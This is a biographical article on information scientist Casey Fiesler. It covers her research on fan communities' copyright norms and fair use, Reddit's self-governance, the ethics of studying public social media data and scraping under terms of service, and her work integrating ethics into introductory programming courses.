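# Casey Fiesler's career: from copyright law to the ethics of AI

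## Psychology, law and copyright in fan communities, 2003 to 2015

Casey Fiesler is an American scholar of technology ethics and policy who works mainly on artificial intelligence and the internet. According to her website biography, she is the William R. Payden Endowed Professor and an associate professor of information science at the University of Colorado Boulder. Years of writing fan fiction (stories by fans about characters from existing books, films and games) led her to copyright law, and from there she came to AI.

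### Four degrees

Fiesler earned a bachelor's in applied psychology from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in 2003. The earliest publication on her university CV (Fiesler, 2024) compares two kinds of feedback for people learning to use a home medical device. She stayed on for a master's in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them, and finished it in 2005. At 21, as a new master's student, she met Amy Bruckman, the Georgia Tech professor who later supervised her doctorate.

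Fiesler then studied law at Vanderbilt University, where she specialised in intellectual property and internet law and earned a JD in 2009. Law students learn to argue about how an unclear rule applies to new facts, and she later connected this way of thinking, along with science fiction, to her work on ethics. She returned to Georgia Tech for a PhD in human-centered computing, which she completed in 2015. The programme draws on psychology, sociology, communication and design as well as computer science.

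Fiesler did her doctorate after a law degree, which is an unusual order. In *Everything I Needed to Know*, a look back at her early work, Fiesler (2018) recalled the reason she gave when she applied. She thought legal scholars speculated a great deal about how law and technology affect people, while HCI researchers had little to say about law, and she wanted to work between the two fields.

Fiesler also belonged to the community she later studied. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile of her, she wrote over 500,000 words of fan fiction between 2002 and 2010.

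### Fair use and the Barbie remix

Copyright gives authors control over adaptations of their work as well as over copies. A fan who writes a new adventure for Luke Skywalker therefore needs either permission or an exception. In the United States the exception is fair use, which allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work and which judges apply case by case. Under the Copyright Act of 1976 they weigh four factors, which Fiesler, Feuston and Bruckman (2015), in *Understanding Copyright Law in Online Creative Communities*, set out as follows:

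1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the original work;
3. how much of the original the new work takes, and how substantial that part is;
4. the effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

Fiesler made her best-known remix in 2014, while she was still a doctoral student. She rewrote *Barbie: I Can Be a Computer Engineer*, a children's book in which Barbie designs a game but leaves the programming to two male friends. Fiesler reused the pictures and changed the words so that Barbie could program. Her CU Boulder faculty profile, *Casey Fiesler*, describes the result as a feminist remix and mentions that National Public Radio covered it. In *Remix This Talk*, a page for people who had heard her speak, Fiesler (2014) paired the remix with a fair use analysis.

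The first factor favours the remix, since it criticises the book and she gave it away. The second counts somewhat against it, because courts protect imaginative works more strongly than factual ones. The third is harder to judge, because she borrowed a good deal, but a critic has to borrow enough for readers to recognise the target. The fourth is the effect on the market. Hardly anyone would read the remix as a substitute for the book, and sales that a publisher loses because readers agree with a criticism do not count as harm.

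That makes a strong case for fair use, but Fiesler had told Georgia Tech earlier the same year that nobody knows for sure that a use is fair until a judge says so in a lawsuit. In 2017 Mattel, the maker of Barbie, hired her as a consultant on *Code Camp with Barbie and Friends*, a book about the concepts behind coding, and she wrote its introduction.

### The 2008 law note

Fiesler was a law student when she published her first argument about fan works, in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment and Technology Law*. Copyright owners were alarmed about YouTube at the time. They could object to someone uploading a whole television episode, but they had trouble distinguishing that from a fan's video made from clips. In their principles for such sites, they promised to accommodate fair use but gave little guidance on how. Fiesler found the alarm puzzling because fans had been making remix videos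 for decades, and some still shared them on VHS cassettes when YouTube appeared.

In the note, Fiesler argued that fan communities have strong social norms, unwritten rules that a community teaches and enforces itself, without courts. The two that matter most for copyright are that fans should not sell fan works and should give credit. These norms restrain much the same behaviour that copyright owners want to stop, which she argued helped explain why the two sides had coexisted fairly peacefully. She suggested that owners who could not decide which user-made works to tolerate might follow the fans' norms, and that newer communities might develop similar ones. According to the note's abstract, which appears in Copyright Evidence's *Fiesler (2018)*, a wiki entry, the fans' rules also closely match Creative Commons licences, under which an author reserves some rights, such as the right to be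 credited or to forbid commercial use, and gives up the rest.

Her evidence was posts and comments, mostly from the blogging site LiveJournal, in which fans shamed writers for plagiarising or for selling their stories. She also described FanLib, a company that tried to build a commercial, YouTube-style site for fan fiction. It failed in part because fans objected to outsiders making money from their work, even with the copyright owners' approval.

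The note won a Burton Award for Legal Writing in 2009. Fiesler noticed its weak point herself. She had written "is likely" in two important claims: that the threat of removal would scare fans out of posting lawful videos, and that fans followed the rules out of fear of each other as well as of copyright owners. She had watched fans scold each other online, but she had not asked anyone why they obeyed.

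### Asking the remixers

She spent about five years of her doctorate on this research, funded by a National Science Foundation grant that Bruckman led. In 2010 she also co-wrote "Fuzzy Micro-Agents for Interactive Narrative", a technical AI paper about software for stories that change depending on what the user does. It is the first conference paper on her CV. In 2011 she held a Google Policy Fellowship at Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences she had recommended in the note.

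For "Remixers' Understandings of Fair Use Online" (2014), Fiesler and Bruckman interviewed people who make fiction, art, video, graphics and music out of existing work. Fiesler did not use the words "fair use" until the end of each interview, so the interviewees had to explain in their own terms what they thought was allowed. Their answers still corresponded to the four factors of fair use law, and some people used the legal term "transformative".

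They also made the same mistakes. Georgia Tech listed three that appeared across every kind of media: that a use is fair if and only if nobody sells it, that anything educational is exempt, and that giving credit is part of the legal test. Whether a use is commercial is only one of several factors, education has no blanket exemption, and credit is not a factor.

The interviewees also made finer moral distinctions than the law does. They distinguished selling a work from "profiting" by it, and one objected even to banner advertisements on a page that carried remixes. They thought people treated small artists with more care than they treated big companies. Several argued that fan works help the original by bringing it new audiences.

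Fiesler and Bruckman also found chilling effects, in which people give up something lawful because they fear legal trouble. After YouTube took down one of her fan videos, one woman stopped sharing them there and posted them only to her personal journal, though she wished more people could see them. Fiesler partly blamed the way YouTube taught users about copyright. The site made users who had received copyright complaints watch a cartoon in which the text of the fair use statute crushes a woodland creature while a voice recommends a qualified attorney. Fiesler found that remixers who knew more about the law were more confident and less likely to hold back.

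### 339 conversations

Fiesler and colleagues next studied what creators were already telling each other in public, which didn't depend on people agreeing to be interviewed. In spring 2013 they scraped the open forums of eight sites, two each for art, music, video and writing, including YouTube and the art site DeviantArt. They searched for sixteen words such as "copyright", "permission" and "stole", which left nearly 100,000 posts with their replies. They drew posts from these at random, keeping only real discussions of copyright and no more than 50 from any site, until they had 339. Fiesler and one other person coded the posts and checked their agreement on a tenth of the material. The researchers left out usernames, although anyone could read the forums. Fiesler's next large subject was how researchers should treat such public posts.

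By their estimate copyright came up in between 2 and 13 per cent of posts, depending on the site. Three per cent of DeviantArt's posts still comes to hundreds of thousands of conversations, on a site with no features that prompt the topic. Most of the discussions described a problem, and the researchers sorted the problems into five types:

- how to avoid trouble when using someone else's work;
- what to do after an accusation or a removal;
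- fear that others will copy one's own work;
- what to do when they have;
- incomplete information, which ran through all the rest.

The advice was poor and tended to be strict, with "no, you can't" a more common answer than "yes, if". People with no credentials answered with complete confidence, while the few real lawyers hedged. Users were constantly told to ask the owner's permission or consult a lawyer. Both suggestions are sensible but nearly useless to an amateur, because large companies seldom reply and lawyers are expensive. When one YouTube user asked whether the music in a video could lead to jail, people explained the site's system of strikes, but nobody mentioned that jail was not a risk.

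The paper won a Best Paper Award, given to the top 1 per cent of submissions, at the 2015 conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work and Social Computing. Its method limits its evidence for chilling effects. Posts show what people asked and what others told them, but the researchers could rarely see what a person did after reading bad advice, although some creators wrote that they were leaving YouTube over its copyright policies. People with no copyright trouble also have little reason to start a thread about it.

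In a 2016 paper, Fiesler, Bruckman and Cliff Lampe of the University of Michigan examined the terms of service of thirty sites for user-made content. Nearly all required a college reading level. The licences, which set out what a site may do with a user's work, differed so much that understanding Instagram's did not help a user understand Flickr's. In a survey, the terms that people disliked most, such as a licence they could never revoke, were also the ones they were most likely to wrongly believe a site had not imposed.

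### Wrong about the law, agreed on the rules

The remixers misread the law, took bad advice and could not understand the fine print, yet they largely agreed on how to behave. Fiesler's dissertation, *The Role of Copyright in Online Creative Communities* (2015), was mainly about explaining why. It started from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that four forces regulate what people do: law, norms, markets and architecture, which online means the design of the software. All four apply at once to someone posting a remix, and they can conflict.

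A dispute on Twisting the Hellmouth, a *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* fan fiction site, shows how a fan community's rules can differ from copyright law. Fiesler and colleagues recount that a writer there asked whether fans may base a story on another fan's story. If fan fiction is fair use, the law requires no permission. The moderators proposed a stricter rule, under which writers would ask the first author, wait two weeks, and go ahead with credit if no reply came, but take the story down if the author ever objected. Some members wanted to require explicit permission every time. The writer who had asked pointed out a double standard, since nobody on the site had asked the television writers for permission, but agreed to follow the custom.

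Fiesler conducted a second set of interviews only about norms. Her slides list 33 interviewees across the two interview studies (Fiesler, 2015) and 15 for the version she later published with Bruckman (Fiesler, 2020). These numbers are small, though she reported that new interviews soon stopped producing new themes. The norms concerned credit, permission, money and secrecy (keeping fan work away from outsiders). Newcomers learned them by watching others. The norms carried over when the community moved to a new website, and sometimes they became written site policy.

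The community's own rules largely explain why fans made the same mistakes about the law. A fan who believes that the law requires credit has probably mistaken a community rule for a legal one, and fans pass the mistake on because they learn from one another. The confusion does little harm in court, since a fan who sells nothing is already better placed on the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use, and often on the fourth, the effect on the market. The interviewees worried more about other fans than about copyright owners, except for video makers, who feared YouTube's quick removals. Many followed the community's rules without any threat because they shared the values behind them, so the 2008 guess was right on this point.

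Fiesler also found what she called a "fundamental flaw" in the note. She had seen no reason why other online communities could not police themselves as fans did. The interviews showed her that fans are a close-knit group with decades of shared history, kept close by their secrecy. Users of a big open platform have none of that, so she no longer expected the fans' system to spread, though she still thought copyright owners could learn from it.

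In the dissertation and the 2015 paper, she therefore advised website designers to explain copyright policies in plain language, watch for users' questions, provide a place to discuss them, take existing norms into account when writing policy, and build guidance into the upload page. She treated confusing law as a usability problem that designers can work on without a change to the statute.

### Archive of Our Own

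Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction archive, had already done much of this. Fans built and run it so that they don't have to depend on companies like FanLib. It held nearly five million works in the year it won a Hugo Award, a leading science fiction prize, according to Fordham IPLJ's *The Organization for Transformative Works and the Legal Fight for Fandom* (2019). Its parent, the Organization for Transformative Works, is a non-profit that also defends the legal rights of fan creators.

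Fiesler has sat on the organisation's legal committee since 2009. The committee writes briefs for courts and answers fans' questions about copyright. The organisation also took part in the 2009 proceedings over an exemption that lets makers of non-commercial remix videos bypass the copy protection on their sources. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor on the same committee, was one of Fiesler's dissertation examiners. So Fiesler was studying a project of an organisation she volunteered for, which must have helped her understand it and gave her a stake in its reputation.

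For the study, which she published with Shannon Morrison and Bruckman in 2016, Fiesler interviewed the archive's developers, staff and users. The paper is a case study in feminist HCI, an approach to design concerned with whose needs and values software serves. She says a major reason for the archive's success was that its developers deliberately built the community's norms into its software and policies. The site has features for crediting the work that inspired a story, and its terms of service are far easier to read than most. People who built a site or chose to stay on it tend to speak well of it, so the interviews are better evidence of how the developers made their choices than of why the archive thrived.

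Some of those choices went beyond copying what fans already did. The crediting features also nudge users towards accepting remixes of other fans' remixes, which members of Twisting the Hellmouth had wanted to forbid without permission. The developers had taken a side, as had YouTube's engineers when they built a system that compares each upload with files from copyright owners and flags the matches. That system can detect that a video contains a song, but it can't weigh the four factors of fair use.

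## The Internet Rules Lab and the ethics of using public data, 2015 to 2023

Fiesler joined the University of Colorado Boulder in 2015 as an assistant professor and a founding member of its information science department. In the biography it wrote for her arrival, the university still described her as a specialist in copyright in online creative communities. She was also affiliated with computer science and was a fellow at Silicon Flatirons, the law school's center for law, technology and entrepreneurship. The university promoted her to associate professor in 2022.

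At Boulder, Fiesler and her students do their research as the Internet Rules Lab, which she directs. According to CU Boulder's directory *Information Science Research Labs*, the lab studies the intersection of technology and governance, and its work includes ethics, social justice and education. Aaron Jiang, whom Fiesler supervised with her colleague Jed Brubaker, finished his doctorate there in 2020 and later worked at Meta. Brianna Dym, who wrote with Fiesler about privacy in fan communities, finished in 2022 and moved to the University of Maine. Others who trained with Fiesler, including Nathan Beard and Shamika Klassen, co-authored the studies below.

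### How Reddit's communities govern themselves

Fiesler had come to doubt that users of a big open platform could police themselves as fans did. Reddit was a good place to study the problem because it consists of more than a million smaller communities, called subreddits, and the moderators of each one write its rules. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) set out to describe those rules in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*. Joshua McCann and Kyle Frye, two of the five authors, had worked on the project as undergraduates.

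The researchers randomly selected 1,000 of the 10,000 subreddits they had collected in November 2016 and read their rules by hand. Only 523 had rules, about seven each on average. The researchers sorted these 3,789 rules into 24 overlapping types, such as harassment, spoilers and formatting. They then used the results to train classifiers, programs that predict from a subreddit's description whether it has rules and of what kind, and ran these on 100,000 subreddits from April 2017. About a quarter of the larger set had rules, probably a lower share because it included many more inactive communities.

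Statistics such as a subreddit's age and number of subscribers were barely better than chance at predicting whether it had rules, though more active subreddits were more likely to have them. A subreddit's topic seemed to matter more. Among writing subreddits, 79 per cent had rules, as did 78 per cent of art subreddits but only 6 per cent of those for a few friends. Of the art subreddits with rules, 56 per cent had one about copyright, compared with about 10 per cent of all subreddits with rules.

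Moderators rarely copied each other. Only 3 per cent of the rules that the team read by hand appeared word for word in more than one subreddit. But the rules were similar in substance to each other and to "Reddiquette", a guide to good behaviour that Reddit's users wrote for the whole site. Subreddit descriptions referred to this guide more often than to the company's rules. Of the 100,000 subreddits, 3,674 mentioned Reddiquette and 164 mentioned terms of service or the company's content policy.

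The larger dataset is less reliable on particular types of rule. When the researchers classified rules by hand, they found a rule against harassment in 24 per cent of the subreddits that had rules, while the classifiers found one in under 3 per cent. Quieter communities may need such rules less, but the classifiers also had few examples of some types to learn from. Since the team didn't interview moderators or follow the rules over time, they could not tell whether Reddiquette had shaped the subreddits' rules or the other way round. For *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues later collected 67,545 unique rules and followed communities over time. Members' opinions of how their community was run improved as soon as it added a rule, but the effect faded after six months.

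### Who checks the researchers

Fiesler's team had gathered the Reddit data through the site's application programming interface (API), an official way for software to request data. Her 2015 forum study had also relied on posts that anyone could read. This kind of research was growing quickly, and some of it had caused scandals. In 2014 an experiment on the emotions of Facebook users, who had not consented to it, caused an outcry. In 2016 a researcher scraped profiles from the dating site OkCupid, against its terms, and published them without making them anonymous. Fiesler had been co-organising workshops on the ethics of studying people online since 2015. After years of studying the rules that users followed, she now turned to those of researchers.

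Her main funding for this came from PERVADE (Pervasive Data Ethics for Computational Research), a National Science Foundation project that began in September 2017 with a budget of $2,994,912. On her CV, Fiesler lists six investigators at five institutions, led by Katie Shilton of the University of Maryland. Fiesler's share was $422,315, about 14 per cent.

US universities that accept federal funding must have an institutional review board to approve research on human subjects, but these boards often don't review studies of public data. Under US regulations, a project counts as human subjects research if the investigator gets data by intervening or interacting with a person, or if the data is identifiable private information. Someone who downloads a million public tweets contacts nobody, and the tweets are not private. Many boards therefore conclude that they don't need to review the project,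 whatever the tweets are about.

When Jessica Vitak and colleagues surveyed review boards in 2017, only a third of respondents thought boards should evaluate studies that scrape web data, and 5 per cent thought scraping should require consent beforehand. Proferes wrote in *Twitter Research Ethics Beyond the IRB* (2021) that more than 2,000 papers had used Twitter data in three years, and that few projects reported an ethics review.

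The regulations assume that studying a public post does its author no further harm, but quoting a post can bring it to people its author never expected to reach. In one case, a journalist read a tweet in a research paper, searched for the words and contacted the tweet's author, who had not known about the study. Fiesler returned to the problem in 2022 in "No Humans Here", a paper with Jessica Pater and Michael Zimmer on the limits of institutional review.

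### Asking Twitter users

When no review board was involved, researchers most often asked whether the data was public. Fiesler wanted to know whether the people who wrote the posts would accept that as sufficient reason to use them. In July 2016 she and Nicholas Proferes of the University of Kentucky surveyed Twitter users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They paid $1.50 per survey. After dropping 26 careless or incomplete responses, they had 368, and they based their results on the 268 people who mainly used public accounts. Most lived in the United States, and their average age was 32.

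The results appeared as Fiesler and Proferes (2018), *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*. Of the 268 respondents, 61 per cent had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets, and 43 per cent believed that researchers needed permission to do so, although Twitter's privacy policy named universities among the organisations that might analyse public tweets. Sixty-five per cent said that researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission.

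That sounds like a strong objection to the research, but most of the same people were willing to take part. If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53 per cent would agree and only 14 per cent would refuse, while the rest said it would depend. On what it depended is clearer from a set of questions in which Fiesler and Proferes varied the circumstances:

| A researcher uses your tweet, and... | Somewhat or very uncomfortable |
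|---|---|
| it came from your protected account | 75% |
| nobody told you | 67% |
| you had since deleted it | 64% |
| the paper quotes it with your username | 56% |
| the paper quotes it anonymously | 26% |
| the study covers only a few dozen tweets | 47% |
| the study covers millions of tweets | 21% |
| a person reads it | 37% |
| only a computer program analyses it | 17% |

People felt safest when their posts were among millions and only a program read them. Fiesler and Proferes warned that this comfort may be misplaced, because people can be identified in large datasets and algorithms can be biased. The warning matters more now that companies scrape public posts to train AI models, because that is the kind of use that worried people least.

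Fiesler and Proferes found no statistically significant link between comfort and age, gender, education or the number of tweets a person had sent. They had thought younger people or heavier users might be more comfortable.

The respondents were paid, and people who answer surveys for money may object less to research than others do. The main results also leave out the 100 respondents with protected accounts, who were less favourable throughout. On the other hand, respondents read early in the survey that researchers usually don't tell the people whose tweets they use, and this may have made them more uneasy before they answered. The differences between circumstances are probably more reliable than any single percentage.

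CU Boulder (2018) announced the study in the week of the Cambridge Analytica revelations, when the public learned that a political data firm had used Facebook users' data. The press covered the study, but some reports got details wrong. Thunder 1320's *Scientists Are "Listening" to Our Tweets* reported that 61 per cent thought the practice would breach research ethics, when that figure applied only to those who already believed that researchers needed permission. Fiesler told reporters that research was among the less harmful things that could happen to a tweet, and that people did not need to leave social media.

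### What the terms of service forbid

Some researchers would scrape a site unless its terms of service forbade it. Fiesler had already shown that hardly anyone could understand such terms, and she and her colleagues Beard and Brian Keegan now read the provisions on data collection.

Fiesler, Beard and Keegan (2020), in *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, began with Wikipedia's list of 165 social networking sites. They kept those that still worked, had terms of service and had appeared in at least one research paper. This left 116 sites, whose terms they copied in November 2017. The average document was 5,520 words long. Fiesler's legal training helped them decide which clauses counted, and they found restrictions on collecting data at 91 sites. Many sites had more than one kind:

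- 63 banned automated collection;
- 47 had a general ban that did not specify a method;
- 24 required permission, from the site or from its users;
- 14 banned collection by hand, which could include copying and pasting.

Sites sometimes defend scraping bans by saying that bots overload their servers, but copying by hand doesn't. The 14 sites that banned copying by hand seem to have wanted to keep the data to themselves or to protect their users, and the wording rarely makes clear which.

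Only four sites mentioned any particular purpose for collecting data, and none made an exception for academic research. FetLife, a social network for people interested in kink, banned research without its written consent. Thirty-two sites mentioned personal information, but few explained what that covered. Some terms banned "spiders" and others "crawlers", which are much the same software, so a researcher could not tell whether the difference mattered.

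The law was not much clearer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US statute against hacking, penalises unauthorised access to computers, and prosecutors had sometimes treated breaking a site's terms as a crime under it. Judges were often sceptical, and one pointed out in 2012 that this reading could send people to prison for exaggerating their looks online. In 2017 a court ruled against LinkedIn, which had invoked the act to stop the company hiQ from scraping public profiles. The government had never used the act against anyone for breaking terms to do research or journalism, but Fiesler and her co-authors still thought caution was reasonable, especially where students might face the consequences.

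This uncertainty has lasted. Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, wrote that website owners enforce bans on scraping only loosely because it is not always clear when their terms are binding. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026), still listed breach of contract, violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and copyright infringement among the claims that a scraper might face.

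Fiesler, Beard and Keegan concluded that terms of service should not alone determine whether a use of data is ethical. Breaking them can sometimes be right, because researchers may have to do so to test whether a website discriminates. If researchers always followed the terms, a company could admit only those who would portray it favorably. Following the terms can also do harm. An app called Samaritans Radar let people monitor their friends' tweets for signs of suicide risk without the friends' consent. Its creators told critics that the tweets were public and that the app followed Twitter's rules, but they closed it after public pressure.

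### "Data is people"

From March 2018, Fiesler gave more than a dozen talks titled "Data Is People" to audiences that included university data scientists and staff at Bloomberg. In the scraping paper, she and her co-authors credited the idea to Matthew Zook and colleagues, who had proposed in 2017 that researchers should assume data are people until proven otherwise.

In practice, researchers who follow the slogan need a reason to think their work won't harm the people whose posts they use, instead of assuming that using public posts is harmless until they find a reason to worry. They have to know what the posts contain, who will read the results and what the people who wrote the posts might reasonably have expected. A study of television habits can quote tweets more freely than a study of drug use, even if the tweets in both are equally public.

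A serious objection to requiring consent is that people who post in public have chosen to be seen, and researchers don't ask people who write letters to newspapers for permission to analyse them. Researchers also could not get consent from everyone who wrote several million tweets. If they tried, only the willing would reply, which would skew the sample. Research on the spread of disease and on how people communicate in disasters has depended on Twitter data, and a strict consent rule would have stopped much of it. Some scholars have therefore argued that online research should be exempt from informed consent, and others that even checking every site's terms is too burdensome.

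Fiesler accepts a good part of this. She and Proferes wrote that a ban on using public data in research would be as bad as using it with no thought for ethics. They suggested asking permission only where there is a reasonable way to do it, and otherwise telling people afterwards or letting them opt out. They also advised against using deleted tweets and against quoting tweets word for word without a reason, since anyone can search for the words. Most of these steps take little effort, and a study of millions of tweets can usually avoid quoting any of them. Fiesler also replied that the argument about costs included the harm to the website but left out the harm to its users.

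Her position is weaker on enforcement. If everything depends on context, someone has to judge that context, and it is usually the researcher, who wants the study to go ahead. Two careful people could reach opposite decisions about the same dataset, and Fiesler, Beard and Keegan admitted that some readers would find their conclusions frustrating.

Fans had worked out norms together to deal with a similar problem, and Fiesler spent a lot of time trying to get researchers to do the same. She joined the ethics committee of SIGCHI, the main scholarly society for HCI, in 2016 and chaired it from 2021 to 2023. She took part in many open meetings at the field's conferences, including one subtitled "Working Towards Community Norms". A committee like this can give advice that a review board does not, but researchers outside HCI have no particular reason to follow it.

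### Black Twitter and photographs of faces

Two papers from 2023 extended the argument to cases where the advice for tweets is not enough. Shamika Klassen, one of Fiesler's doctoral students, had led earlier work with her on Black Twitter, the loose community of Black users on the platform. That work compared Black Twitter with the *Negro Motorist Green Book*, a guide that helped Black travellers find places that would serve them during segregation. Their 2023 paper, whose title begins "This isn't your data, friend", uses Black Twitter as a case study in the ethics of research with public data.

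Fiesler and Proferes had noted that online research can harm whole groups as well as individuals, a problem that a survey of individuals cannot settle. A researcher could remove every username from a set of tweets and still draw attention to a conversation its members were having among themselves, or describe them in a way they would reject. One member's permission does not cover the others. In the scraping paper, Fiesler and her co-authors had recommended asking a community's members or moderators what they expect, which is easier on a subreddit than in a community with no moderators and no clear boundary.

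The other paper, led by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and co-authored by Fiesler, is about computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Developers train and test computer vision systems on large collections of pictures, many of which show people. The researchers mapped how a person becomes an entry in such a dataset and how far anyone can trace the entry back to that person. The usual precautions for text, such as paraphrasing a tweet, work badly for pictures of faces.

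Fiesler had already written about related problems in her 2020 paper on scraping. It mentions an experiment that used photographs of faces to try to detect sexual orientation, and warns that software for recognising gender could harm transgender people. In both cases the photographs might be public and the site's terms might allow anyone to collect them. In October 2023 she gave a version of her talk "When Data is People", which covered the use of public data in AI as well as in research.

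## Teaching ethics to programmers and the CAREER award, 2018 to 2026

People who scrape posts and assemble image datasets mostly learned their skills in computing courses, and Fiesler thought those courses taught too little ethics. In an April 2021 interview with the University of Colorado Boulder, *Intervention! How Ethical Speculation Could Prevent Future Tech Trouble*, she said many students at many universities had told her they barely heard about ethics.

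US computer science programmes have had to cover ethics for accreditation since the mid-2000s, but each one decides how. Many use a separate course in the third or fourth year. In *Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes* (2021), Fiesler, Friske and colleagues argued that this was not enough. Many people who learn to program take only a course or two and never reach the ethics course. A separate course also suggests that ethics is not part of the technical work, a view one computer science professor had taken in 1996, when he wrote that ethics was "not doing computer science". And students form their professional values as they study, so two or three years of programming without any ethics may be too long. Fiesler teaches a separate ethics course herself and wanted to add to such courses, not replace them.

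### What the courses covered

Fiesler had started an online spreadsheet of syllabuses to show that technology ethics courses already existed. She recalled in Civic Tech Field Guide's *I started a Google spreadsheet to track links to tech ethics syllabi* that she entered only her own class, let anyone edit the list and posted it on Twitter. By 2018 about 50 of the listed courses were in computer science departments, and the rest were in fields such as information science, law and philosophy. The list had grown to 259 courses by January 2021.

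In *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2019) analysed 115 syllabuses that instructors had shared. The ethics topics ranged from privacy and biased algorithms to moral philosophy and professional conduct, and many courses also taught policy.

In *More Than "If Time Allows"* (2020), the same three researchers, Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, compared 31 separate AI ethics courses with 20 technical AI courses that included some ethics, all at US universities. Of the separate courses, 87 per cent covered bias, 71 per cent automation and robots, 55 per cent law and policy, and 32 per cent privacy. Only one of the 51 courses mentioned accessibility for disabled people, and the environmental impact of computing hardly appeared.

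The 20 technical courses were among the 12 per cent of technical courses that mentioned ethics in an earlier survey of AI, machine learning and data science courses at 20 leading computer science programmes. Most left ethics to the last two classes, and one listed it as something to discuss "if time allows". The ethical topics they covered were mainly bias, fairness and privacy, perhaps because computer scientists can treat these as mathematical problems.

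Neither sample was representative. Instructors who share a syllabus online are probably more interested in the subject than most, and a syllabus can leave out topics the instructor covers in class. Both studies also predate ChatGPT, so the proportions have probably changed.

### Ethics in the first programming course

Fiesler's solution was to teach ethics in introductory programming courses, where it would reach everyone who learns to code. She had already co-written *Ethics Education in Context* (Skirpan, Beard and colleagues, 2018), about ethics activities in an existing technical course. From April 2019 to December 2021, she had a $117,777 grant and a $53,538 supplement from the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, whose funders included Mozilla and the Omidyar Network.

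In the 2019–20 academic year, her team tried the idea in three introductory courses at Boulder, the largest with about 700 students. Ethics specialists rewrote the scenarios in existing assignments so that students practised the same programming skills on a problem that raised ethical questions. Instructors of such large classes have little time to spare, so the team replaced only two assignments in each course and did not grade the ethics.

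In one assignment, students learn to use lists and files by writing a program that recommends applicants for college:

1. The program reads a file of fictional applicants. Each has a grade average, a score on the SAT admissions test, a rating for how difficult their school courses were, and a score for "demonstrated interest", which colleges work out from such things as whether an applicant opens their emails.
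2. It multiplies each number by a given weight, adds up the results and lists the applicants with the best totals.
3. Students consider whom the formula might miss, such as someone with no interest score because they have no computer at home, or someone with excellent grades who had one bad day at the SAT.
4. They write more code to find these unusual cases.
5. The class discusses bias, and how far an algorithm should make such decisions.

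If every score is out of 100 and interest counts for a tenth of the total, an applicant with 90 on everything else and 0 for interest gets 81 and loses to one with 82 on everything. The code has done what the assignment required, and the student who wrote it can see why the result may be unfair.

The other assignment was about personalised advertising. Students wrote a program that guesses whether to put a dog or a cat in an advert, based on how many friends the user has. This led to a discussion of how Cambridge Analytica had tailored its adverts to people's personalities.

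In spring 2020, 135 students in the largest course compared these assignments with their others:

| | Less | About the same | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the admissions assignment | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| Learned from the advertising assignment | 12% | 75% | 13% |
| Found the admissions assignment interesting | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Found the advertising assignment interesting | 20% | 57% | 23% |

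Of the students who responded, 51 per cent were interested in more assignments like these in future classes, and 15 per cent were not. Few thought the ethics content had reduced their technical learning, which is a common worry among instructors. But under a fifth of the class responded, the team did not test what students had learned, and it could not tell whether they liked the ethics or just liked working on a realistic problem.

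Not every student was persuaded. One wrote that the admissions program had no ethical implications for the programmer, because the programmer was only following instructions. Students who struggled with the code also paid less attention to the ethics, and the team saw this most in the course with many non-technical majors. Early ethics teaching mattered most for those majors, who were the least likely to take another computing class.

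A later assignment asks students to remove all posts about dogs from Catter, a social network for cats. They write a filter for the word "dog", extend it when the dogs switch to "doggos" and "dawg", and then add software that detects negative comments about cats. Afterwards they answer written questions about what their code gets wrong. For *This Applies to the Real World*, Jarzemsky, Paup and Fiesler (2023) showed the assignment to 16 students in focus groups, and all but two thought the ethical questions belonged in a computer science class.

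One of them did not want to write a paper for a technical course, and a few worried that instructors would impose their own values. The discussions gave this worry some support. Many of the students concluded that content moderation works so badly that websites would be better off without it, and they rarely mentioned harmful posts that a filter lets through. Because the cats in the story were censoring harmless posts, the assignment may have unintentionally pushed students towards that conclusion.

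### Ethical debt

On 16 September 2020, Fiesler and Garrett, then a doctoral student, published the article "Ethical Tech Starts with Addressing Ethical Debt" in *WIRED*. Programmers take on technical debt when they choose an easy solution now and accept that they will have to fix bugs later. *Innovating like an optimist, preparing like a pessimist* (Fiesler, 2022) similarly defines ethical debt as the consequences of releasing a technology without considering its harms, on the assumption that its makers can deal with them later.

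One of her examples was Zoombombing, in which strangers broke into Zoom video calls to disrupt them or abuse people. The Tang Institute's *Teaching students to live ethically debt free* describes a video essay she made about Zoombombing for computer science teachers and students. Her slides quote Zoom's chief executive: "The risks, the misuse, we never thought about that."

Ethical debt differs from technical debt in two ways. A company can usually fix a bug, but Fiesler pointed out that by the time an ethical problem becomes visible, it has already harmed someone. When she applied the idea to generative AI in 2023, she also pointed out that the consequences of technical debt fall mostly on the company's own programmers, while those of ethical debt may fall on other people. This makes ethical debt easier for a company to ignore.

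### The Black Mirror exercise

To avoid ethical debt, designers have to imagine harms before they release anything, a practice Fiesler calls ethical speculation. Scientists objected that they could not know what bad things might happen. In a 2018 essay for How We Get To Next, she called this a fair point and a good reason to teach speculation. She wanted programmers to spot problems in a new technology the way law students spot legal issues in a case, and to imagine future problems the way science fiction writers do.

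The essay introduced a classroom exercise based on *Black Mirror*, a television series in which each episode takes a current technology a step further, usually with bad results. The exercise, the Black Mirror Writers Room, goes as follows:

1. The instructor compares episodes with recent controversies, which also helps students who have not seen the series.
2. Small groups choose an issue or a technology, such as online harassment or biased algorithms.
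3. Each group works out where the technology might be in the future, what harm it could do and whose story would best show the danger.
4. The group writes a short description of its episode on a slide that looks like a Netflix page.
5. The groups present their episodes and discuss a "Light Mirror", meaning what people could do now to prevent that future.

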